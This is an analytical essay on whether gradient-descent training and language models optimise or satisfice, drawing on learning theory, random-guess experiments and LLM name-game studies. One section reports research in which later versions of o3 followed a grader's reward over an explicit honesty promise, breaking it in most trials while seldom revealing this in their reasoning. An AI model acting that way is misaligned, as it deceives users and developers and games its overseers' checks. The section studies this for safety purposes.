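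Guilbeault goes further. He, Caplan and Yang write in their paper that language models imitate human behaviour through a "brute force, statistically optimized approach". In the interview, he says that a model fills a gap in a sentence by looking at every sentence on the internet, while people manage with very little data and settle for an understanding that is good enough.

This description is loose, because a language model processes those sentences only during training. When it later fills a gap, it calculates with fixed parameters. Any brute force therefore happens mostly in training, while Guilbeault's evidence about people comes from their choices in a game.

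### A stand-in for the real aim

Developers want a model to do well on new cases, and the training loss is only a stand-in for that. What they would like to minimise is the expected loss over every case that might come up, where E is the average over the process that generates the data:

J*(θ) = E[L(f(x; θ), y)]

Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish machine learning from pure optimisation, where the only aim is to lower the objective. If developers knew the probability of every possible case, learning would be an ordinary optimisation problem. But they have only a sample, so they lower the loss on it and hope that the expected loss across all cases also falls. It may not, because a network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples.

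The loss function is often a stand-in as well. The developers of a spam filter want it to misclassify as few emails as possible. But a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Finding the minimum by other means is typically intractable, even for a filter that only adds up weighted features. So developers minimise the logarithmic loss.

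Minimising logarithmic loss can work better than minimising errors directly. Suppose a spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 51 per cent for every training email. It makes no errors, but its logarithmic loss is still 0.67, so training continues to separate spam from other emails more clearly. Goodfellow and colleagues report that errors on new cases often keep falling for a long time after errors on the training data have reached zero.

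Training also often ends before it reaches a minimum of the loss. In early stopping, developers test the network on held-out data and stop training when its performance on that data starts to worsen, even if the training loss could still fall quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a network that detects objects in images. The slope of its loss should have shrunk to zero near a minimum, but it grew steeper during training. The network's error on held-out images still fell to a low level.

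A defender of the optimisation view can reply that optimising a stand-in is still optimising. A firm that maximises this year's profit because it hopes to survive for decades is maximising profit, whether or not the plan works. Early stopping does not have to be satisficing either. A developer who stops when the held-out error no longer falls is looking for the lowest held-out error, and has no aspiration level. She would be satisficing if she had decided that an error of 5 per cent was good enough and stopped when the network reached it.

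The same textbook chapter gives a stronger reply. As long as training never repeats an example, each new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of J*, the expected loss on new cases, and not just of J. The first pass through the data therefore follows the slope of J*, with some random error. Later passes reuse examples, so their estimates of that slope are biased. This reply suits large language models, because their developers have so much text that they use much of it only once. But it addresses only the gap between the loss on old text and the loss on new text. Developers also want useful answers, and predicting the next word is a stand-in for that too.

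Stopping short of the minimum can be the best policy. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, divide a model's error into three parts, due to the limits of the type of model, the limited number of examples, and incomplete minimisation of the loss. When data are plentiful and computing time is scarce, time spent reducing the third part leaves less for learning from more examples. They call stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, a "mediocre optimization algorithm", yet find that it does very well on large problems. One reason, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that estimating the slope of the loss from 10,000 examples instead of 100 takes 100 times as much computing but makes the estimate only ten times as accurate.

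A developer who wants the lowest possible error on new cases within a fixed budget should therefore accept rough steps and stop before fully minimising the training loss, just as someone searching optimally for a flat leaves some unseen. The difference between the training loss and the developer's real aim is a good reason not to describe training as purely minimising that loss, but a weak reason to call it satisficing.

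### Probably approximately correct

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed that a learner succeeds if it has a high probability, at least 1 − δ, of finding a rule that is wrong in at most a small share ε of new cases. This standard, which researchers call "probably approximately correct" learning, does not require the learner to find the right rule.

Suppose that a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is right, and sets both ε and δ at 5 per cent. A rule that is wrong in more than 5 per cent of cases has less than a 95 per cent chance of fitting any one random example. Its chance of fitting 199 in a row is less than 0.95^199, or about 0.000037. Even if all 999 of the other rules are this bad, the chance that at least one of them fits every example is below 3.7 per cent. Any rule that fits all 199 examples will therefore do. For R candidate rules, a sufficient number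 of examples is:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln R + ln(1/δ))

With the learner's figures, the right-hand side is 198.07, so she needs 199 examples. (The formula uses a convenient approximation, and 194 would in fact be enough.)

A learner is close to satisficing when she decides in advance how accurate a rule has to be, goes through the candidates in any order and takes the first that fits. She doesn't have to look at the rest, even though one may be better.

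A defender of the optimising view can point out that a rule with no errors on 199 examples has the fewest errors possible, so the learner has also minimised her training error. The two procedures coincide here because she accepts only a rule with a perfect score. They differ when no candidate is perfect. The theory then usually requires a rule whose error is within ε of the best candidate's. In a standard proof, the learner takes the rule with the fewest errors on her sample, so she has to compare them all. With the same tolerances and 1,000 rules, that proof requires 8,478 examples.

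Valiant's standard also applies to the result of learning, not the procedure. A learner could meet it by stopping at the first acceptable rule or by continuing until it found the one with the lowest loss. The formula also explains little about neural networks. By the formula, a network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, would need about 222 million examples, but developers have trained networks of that size successfully with far fewer. Valiant's standard is good evidence that theorists are content with a good-enough result, but it provides little evidence about whether gradient descent searches for one.

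### The best answer to a simpler problem

In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision-maker can find the optimum for a simplified world, or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general, and noted that management scientists had continued to use both. His rule for setting a factory's output was an example of the first.

Training a neural network looks like another example. The training set is a simplified world in which the developers know every case, while the real world will keep producing new ones. Simon and his colleagues assumed quadratic costs because these made the best rule easy to compute, and the developers of the spam filter use a logarithmic loss for a similar reason. If Simon was satisficing, the developers seem to be too. They usually stop training before reaching the optimum even for their simplified world.

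But on this definition hardly anything would count as optimisation, because almost every calculation about the real world simplifies it. An economist who worked out the best production plan for a firm would be satisficing whenever her model left something out. If training counts as satisficing, language models and people also both satisfice, and the contrast Guilbeault draws between them disappears. Gradient descent does not satisfice in the narrower sense, since the basic algorithm has no aspiration level.

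The people who run the training may well satisfice, however. They have to decide how large a network to build, how long to train it and whether it is good enough to release, and they cannot try every alternative. Simon made a similar point about economists who defended maximising theories by saying that their predictions were good enough: "They believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice." Developers can satisfice by using an optimising algorithm, just as the flat-hunter could while using a website that sorts flats by price. Simon's two ways of satisficing therefore describe the developers better than the algorithm.

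### Being optimised and being an optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish between what a system has been optimised to do and what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does not search for anything. Similarly, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier generally does not search for answers with a low error.

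Optimisation can also produce an optimiser with a different objective, as evolution did in producing people. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more of their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow the responses they have evolved. People make plans and compare them, but seldom with the aim of spreading their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. In their example from machine learning, developers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case.

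One can still describe any system as maximising something. The bottle cap maximises a function that equals 1 when the cap does what it does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call this description uninteresting, for much the same reason that the indicator function did not usefully turn satisficers into optimisers. A low loss therefore does not show that a language model is searching for a low loss.

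Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies a similar argument to reinforcement learning, which textbooks often describe as learning to maximise reward. Turner argues that reward mainly strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has not given it a tendency to do so. Because the robot was rewarded only when it cleared rubbish, training selected equally for getting reward and for clearing rubbish.

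Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs rely on conditions that Turner considers unrealistic, such as sufficiently thorough exploration. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner acknowledges that this analysis does not cover training that starts from a trained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already been trained on text about reward, and further training might strengthen an existing tendency to seek it.

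Defenders can accept nearly all of this because it doesn't affect the claim about training. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimisers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. They also allow that a trained network may be an optimiser. The designers of one system, TreeQN, built in a search through possible future actions, and a network might learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

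The distinction weakens Guilbeault's contrast more than the other three arguments do. Yang's derivation of the tolerance principle is compatible with the possibility that evolution or development may have tuned the threshold to save time. If that does not make a child an optimiser, training with gradient descent does not by itself make a language model one. Guilbeault's argument from brute force compares a machine's training with people's choices. A fair test would compare people's choices with language models' choices in the same task, or learning in the brain with gradient descent.

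### Needing more data than a child

Guilbeault also argues that people must learn in a fundamentally different way from language models, because no human has encountered more than a fraction of the text that a model trains on. He gives no figures, but the gap is certainly large. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 73 million in ten years. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and ten trillion is about 137,000 times what the child would hear.

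The conclusion does not follow, because the amount of data a learner needs also depends on what she can rule out at the start. With both tolerances still at 5 per cent, the formula for probably approximately correct learning gives 106 examples for a learner with ten candidate rules, 199 for one with 1,000, and about 13,900 for one with 2^1000. All three can use the same procedure. A child may need fewer words than a language model because evolution has narrowed the possibilities for her, or because she also sees what people are talking about and how they react to her. Guilbeault himself mentions that a language model starts without human intuitions and experience, and that biology may help people.

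Satisficers also don't always need less data than optimisers. The commuter whose target was just below her bus's true rate needed many times more mornings than an optimiser would have.

Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, agrees that people do more with less, but thinks optimisation can explain how. His example is the chess match between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov considered perhaps three moves a second and Deep Blue at least 100,000, yet the games were competitive. Griffiths suggests that human intelligence is partly the ability to use limited resources well, which researchers can model with resource-rational analysis.

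Suppose someone decides whether to play Russian roulette by imagining how it might go. If she pictured the gun firing one time in six, as often as it really would, she would have to imagine the game 38 times to be 99.9 per cent sure of picturing a shot at least once. According to Griffiths, the best method for someone who can imagine only a few outcomes is to picture each one in proportion to its probability multiplied by how good or bad it is. She would then picture the shot almost every time and refuse at once. She would also overestimate how often the gun fires, a kind of mistake that psychologists usually treat as irrational.

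A person can therefore decide on very little evidence and still be using the best method available to her. However, Griffiths worked out the best method himself, so his example shows only that using little evidence is compatible with optimising. He also doubted in 2019 that adding more data and computing power would produce machines as versatile as people. Language models have since become far more versatile than the systems he was discussing, largely through more data and computing power.

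The comparison with a child also involves a language model that starts from nothing, whereas the adults in the name game had spent decades learning a language and dealing with other people. They needed only 20 to 30 rounds to agree on a name because they already knew what a name was. A trained language model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters.

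Guilbeault makes a better point about the kind of data people and models learn from. Developers can hide a word in a sentence and know that some word belongs there, while people have to find out whether there is any pattern to learn. But a child learning to talk also hears sentences that other people have already put in order. And in reinforcement learning, a language model gets a score for what it did and has no hidden word to recover.

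The gap in data is strong evidence that current training gets much less out of each word than a child does. To connect this gap with satisficing, researchers would have to train otherwise identical systems on as many words as a child encounters and show that a system with a good-enough rule learned more than one that minimised its loss.

### Conceptual leaps

In the same interview, Guilbeault says that people often understand things in a sudden leap, and he cites AI researchers who argue that language models have to move in small, continuous steps. He describes the threshold in the name game as such a leap, from nearly random behaviour to a stable rule, and suggests that language models may never be able to understand such a transition. Levitt also reports Guilbeault's view that intuitive leaps set human intelligence apart from machines.

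A leap can be a sudden change in behaviour or a new idea, and the threshold model includes only the first. Once a name reaches the threshold, a player types it every time instead of only some of the time. But she already knew the name, and before then she favoured the names she had seen most rather than choosing at random. A system that changes in small steps can also change its behaviour suddenly. If a network always gives its highest-scoring answer, raising the score of one of two answers from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent reverses its choice. A best-response player switches names just as abruptly.

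Guilbeault is discussing new ideas when he describes mathematicians who hold on to an intuition through ten years of failure and turn out to be right. He grants that others fail and we don't hear about them. He also mentions a study in which mathematicians' movements at the board became more erratic just before an insight. This may reveal something about how people find ideas, but it does not count against optimisation, which often uses randomness too. Stochastic gradient descent, for example, chooses its batches at random.

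Recent mathematics provides a harder test. The determinant and the permanent are formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Mathematicians write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

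Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of it on 23 November 2026. Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes Anthropic's method in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of an existing tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. It settles one case by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", and the other with an argument about the rank of matrices.

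The AI used many familiar parts, but mathematicians had not managed to combine them into a proof in more than four decades, and a prominent research programme on the problem had instead used algebraic geometry. Many human breakthroughs also combine known methods in unexpected ways.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI also proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that had been open since 2009. Three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows roughly as the number of rows to the power 9/4, although many experts had been confident that the true power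 was 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected proving any power above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in the field.

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in their training data. Frequency may explain the parts of these proofs, but the complete arguments cannot have been frequent in the data if nobody had found them before. The results are strong evidence against the claim that systems trained by optimisation cannot reach important new ideas.

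The new solutions are weaker evidence about how AI systems reach them. A system might try an enormous number of combinations and discard those that fail, which few people would call a leap. Aaronson expects that people may need years to understand the solutions, so it is too early to say how closely the ideas resemble human ones. But if "leap" refers only to how a person arrives at an idea, the lack of leaps need not limit what AI can discover.

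Leaps would not be evidence of satisficing anyway. A mathematician who spends ten years on one problem has refused to settle for an easier one. But searching for a proof is much like satisficing, whoever does it, because any valid proof will do. For a table with n rows, Anthropic proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known method takes about 2^n steps. The true number of steps may be far above both bounds, but each bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, which was enough to prove the conjecture.

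## Experiments on how neural networks are trained

Gradient descent finds a network that fits the training data and then keeps lowering the loss, so it is hard to tell which of these makes the network do well on new cases. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by guessing networks at random instead of using gradient descent. If a randomly guessed network that fits the data does equally well on new cases, then a good enough fit explains the performance, and optimisation is only a quick way to get one.

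### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested a literal form of satisficing, which they call guess and check:

1. Draw every parameter at random between −1 and 1.
2. Check whether the network classifies all the training images correctly.
3. If it does, keep it. Otherwise, draw again.

The aspiration level is a perfect score on the training images. The search ends there, even though the loss could fall much further.

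Chiang describes the set-up in the slides *Loss landscape is all you need*. The network was LeNet, an early design for recognising handwritten digits, with more than 10,000 parameters. It had to distinguish two classes of images from either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers used between 2 and 32 training images and 10,000 test images. Fitting so few training images does not guarantee accuracy on the test images, since LeNet can classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly.

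The guessed networks nevertheless did much better on new images than simple linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, parameter settings that fit the training data and also work on new data take up far more volume than those that fit only the training data, so a search that stops at the first fit will probably land on one that works on new data.

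However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses. A satisficer and an optimiser differ in how far they continue after finding a fit, and matching the losses removes much of that difference.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks with each method. Guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on new images. Gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent with the starting parameters that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 per cent with the smaller ones that engineers normally use. Large starting parameters make a network's scores extreme, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the answers are right. The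 slope is then nearly flat and gradient descent hardly changes the parameters, so Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared two satisficing methods.

Peleg and Hein also took guessed networks that already fitted every training image and continued training them by gradient descent. Almost all of them improved on new images, which is direct evidence that optimising beyond a good enough fit can help. But how a network reaches its fit also matters. When the researchers stopped gradient descent after a single pass through the data, the resulting networks still did better than guessed networks with similar losses.

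### Larger training sets

Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the number of training images grows. A classifier that answered at random would fit 16 images in two classes about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore estimated what guessing would find without doing it. Their program moves from network to network by changing a few parameters at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This lets it estimate how many networks have each combination. Guess and check would almost certainly achieve the test accuracy that is most common among networks that fit all the training images.

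Pakman and colleagues used up to 600 training images in ten classes. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either 1 or −1. The longest run took 645 hours. The table shows the percentage of new images that the smallest network classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of pictures of clothes.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
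|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's lead over the random fit shrinks from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. But the largest possible lead in percentage points shrinks as both scores rise. On MNIST, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the lead grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which supports their conclusion.

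Networks picked at random from those that fit the training data have done better in work with larger datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used simulation methods from physics to find typical networks with a given low loss. On four tasks, these networks did at least as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. According to the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), the advantage was larger in networks with fewer units in each layer. A low loss is a stricter standard than correct answers on the training images, so the result suggests a random choice can be good enough if the aspiration level is high.

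Typical networks may also be more robust. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had learned a form of arithmetic and made them memorise noisy new data. Typical networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75 per cent.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a random fit can generalise even in a very large network, provided that a small one could explain the data. A large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, because many of its spare parameters can vary without changing the output. These versions outnumber the fits that work only on the training data. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most roughly proportional to:

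(w × d × W × D) / n

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million parameters. The full formula includes constants and logarithms, so 300,000 is not the number of examples needed. The proof also covers data in which some labels are wrong. But Madhow and Wang point out that running such a learner isn't feasible. Their theorem shows that a fit can be good without optimisation, but for networks of this size only something like gradient descent can find one.

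The theorem also does not show that a random fit is as good as the one gradient descent finds. How the two compare seems to depend on the network's shape. Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider improved gradient descent but not guess and check, while making them deeper tended to hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model called matrix factorisation, that guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth.

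Gradient descent does not find the best available fit either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images is also at a minimum of the loss on just 1 per cent of them. Training on only that 1 per cent never leads to such a network, although it would do better on new images than the ones training finds. The training loss alone does not distinguish between them.

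### Guessing around a trained language model

Random guessing works much better when it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a language model pretrained to predict text, added small random changes to each copy's parameters, and scored every copy on a small set of training problems. The best 50 copies then voted on the answers to new problems. With models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, for the same amount of training computation.

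The comparison favours guessing, because each model trained by reinforcement learning answered only once. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from each of those models, the models scored about 79 per cent on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In a separate fast run, guessing with 2,000 copies scored 70 per cent. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 points of the gain from guessing came from putting answers in the required format, and 12 came from problems the original model had got wrong.

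Guessing failed almost completely for models without pretraining, and did not help a very small model. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a model by a given amount rises with the model's size. A satisficer looking for a modest improvement to a large pretrained model would therefore need few tries. Their own method is gradient-free optimisation rather than satisficing, since it scores all the copies and keeps the best. The experiment suggests that the choice of optimiser matters little late in training, after gradient descent has produced most of the improvement.

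### What early stopping leaves unlearned

Guess and check stops at the first network that fits the training data, while developers who use early stopping may end training before the network fits the data. When they stop affects what the network learns as well as how much, because a network trained by gradient descent learns some things much faster than others.

Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Curvature measures how steep it is. If η is the step size and λ is the curvature in some direction, each step removes a share ηλ of the remaining distance to the minimum in that direction. After t steps, the share of the distance covered is:

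1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent covers 88 per cent of the distance to the minimum in 20 steps along a direction with curvature 1, but only 2 per cent along a direction with curvature 0.01. It would need about 2,100 steps to cover 88 per cent in the second direction.

Suppose a model learns to predict rents from 100 homes, of which 99 are flats and one is a houseboat. It has one parameter for the rent of flats and another for houseboats. If its loss is half the average squared error, the curvature is 0.99 for flats and 0.01 for houseboats. All the rents are 1,000 euros, and both parameters start at zero. After 20 steps, the model predicts 876 euros for a flat and 20 for a houseboat.

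By then the loss has fallen by 97.5 per cent. A developer who considered that good enough would stop with a model that has learned almost nothing about houseboats. This would be a mistake if the rent was typical for a houseboat, but if the owner had charged an absurd rent, stopping early would have kept the model from memorising it. Early stopping helps when the shallow directions contain mostly noise, and does harm when they contain rare but real patterns. Developers check held-out data because the training loss can't distinguish the two.

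Even held-out data can mislead a developer who stops training too soon. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* concerns networks that suddenly generalise long after they reach nearly perfect training accuracy, so a developer who stopped on first reaching that accuracy would not see them generalise.

For language models, reducing the training loss below a certain level is harmful. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some average loss, called the entropy of the data. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model whose training loss falls below this level must be overfitting, meaning it has learned chance features of its training text. It also reports that models trained on a small sample of web text did better on new text when the training took estimates of the entropy into account. Entropy could therefore be a better aspiration level than the minimum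 training loss, but someone has to estimate it first.

### How large training runs end

Developers of large language models generally decide in advance how much computation to use, rather than training until the loss reaches a minimum. They use results from smaller runs to choose the size of the model and the amount of text. They usually also plan the step size, which shrinks towards the end of the run. The run ends when the model has processed the planned amount of text, even if the loss is still falling. Developers may stop sooner if something goes wrong, or continue with more text if they get the funding.

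How developers divide a computing budget between model size and training data can matter more than how close they get to a minimum. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took about as much computing as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. In principle, the smaller model has a higher lowest possible loss, but DeepMind could get it much closer to that loss with the same budget.

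A training run that ends when its budget is spent is not satisficing, because no aspiration level determines when it stops. It is more like deciding in advance to visit six flats and take the best. The developers optimise when they choose the model and the amount of training text that should give the lowest loss for the money.

### Models that follow the grader

Most of these experiments measure how well a trained network performs, not what, if anything, it aims for. That question is more pressing in reinforcement learning, where a program called a grader scores the model's work, because a model that aims for a high score will usually behave just like one that aims to do what its developers intended.

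Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or its developer. They took saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

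The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too.

The model could finish one coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 trials.

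| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high in the early version and nearly 70 times as high in the late version. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. But this should affect both copies, so it cannot easily explain why the gap between them was so much wider in the late version.

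Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

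This change would have been harder to see in the models' written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The evidence is limited to one training run without safety training, and mainly to coding. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model that follows the grader in coding may not do so in ordinary conversation.

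Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on the grader's preferences, because following those preferences scores well in many environments. More varied training could have the same effect, even without more computing. If developers run 100,000 training episodes spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only 100. Working out what the grader wants may earn reward in all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

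The results for o3 show more than a habit that reward happened to strengthen, though they do not show that the trained model optimises reward. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot did not need any idea of reward. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when only its information about the grader changed, so it must have represented the grader in some way and acted on that representation. Turner left open this case, in which training starts from a language model that has already read about reward.

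An optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would also search through possible actions for the one with the highest expected reward. The model could instead follow a simple rule, such as doing whatever the grader is known to reward. The promise task can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model had only two actions to choose from. It also can't distinguish a model whose goal is the highest score from one whose goal is a passing score, since both would break the promise.

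A task with more than two levels of success could distinguish satisficing from maximising. For example, a program might face ten tests, each taking more effort to pass than the last. If the documents described a grader that required eight passes but gave extra points for the ninth and tenth, a model maximising its reward would try for all ten, while a satisficing model whose aspiration level was a passing score would stop at eight.

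## Language models tested on tasks given to people

Researchers have given trained language models many of the tasks that psychologists and economists use to study how people learn. The instructions usually tell the model to score as many points as possible, but in most of these experiments the models commit to an option before they have enough evidence to know that it is the best. This resembles satisficing, but the models show little sign of an aspiration level, and some keep choosing an option that fails three times in four. Nearly all the models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so the stronger ones of late 2026 may behave differently.

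### Name games among language models

In the interview McDowell published in June 2026, Guilbeault said that he and his colleagues had repeated their experiments with language models, and that the models behaved as one would expect optimisers to. He planned to submit the results for publication soon, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Until they do, nobody outside the project can check which models the team tested or what instructions the models were given.

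*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports another name game, played by groups of 24 copies of the same model. The models tested were Llama-2-70b-Chat, from 2023, and Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. In each encounter, a copy chose one of ten letters. It gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. Its prompt listed the letters in random order and described its last five encounters, but did not mention a wider group.

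Every model's groups agreed on a single letter, and three models' groups did so by round 15. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement. To see how the copies chose, the researchers reduced the options to Q and M. After one encounter, a copy of Llama-3.1 kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. A satisficer would do this if a match met its aspiration level and a mismatch didn't. A best-response player would do the same, because with two letters, switching after a mismatch means choosing the partner's letter.

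If a copy matches on Q, then plays Q again in the next encounter and meets a partner who plays M, imitation predicts that it will stay with Q, the last letter that worked. Best response predicts even odds, because the copy's partners have played each letter once. Centola and Baronchelli's older model also predicts even odds. Llama-3.1 switched to M 94 per cent of the time, and to Q 84 per cent of the time when the letters were reversed.

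The model seems to have mostly followed its latest partner, which can be a good policy in a group that is changing quickly. But after two mismatches in a row, it did so 85 per cent of the time if that partner had played M and only 45 per cent if the partner had played Q. The older model still reproduced how quickly whole groups reached agreement, so a good fit to a group's progress is weak evidence of how its members choose.

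These games can't show whether language models use the tolerance principle's threshold. With a memory of five encounters, the principle allows three exceptions, so a letter needs to appear only twice. The most frequent letter always does, unless all five letters are different, in which case a best-response learner has no favourite either. A threshold learner who commits to the leading letter therefore makes the same choices as a best-response learner. With only two letters, the two learners first differ at a memory of 11, where a six-to-five lead falls short of the threshold. How much Guilbeault's unpublished results can show will therefore depend partly on how many encounters his models had in memory.

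People and language models can also get similar results while reaching agreement in different ways. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found that people and models each developed conventions in a communication game when playing with their own kind, but not when playing with each other.

### Groups with favourite words

Groups of language models favour particular words when they form conventions, even though conventions are supposed to be arbitrary. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of eleven pairs of words, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. They could then simulate very large groups without running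 the model each time.

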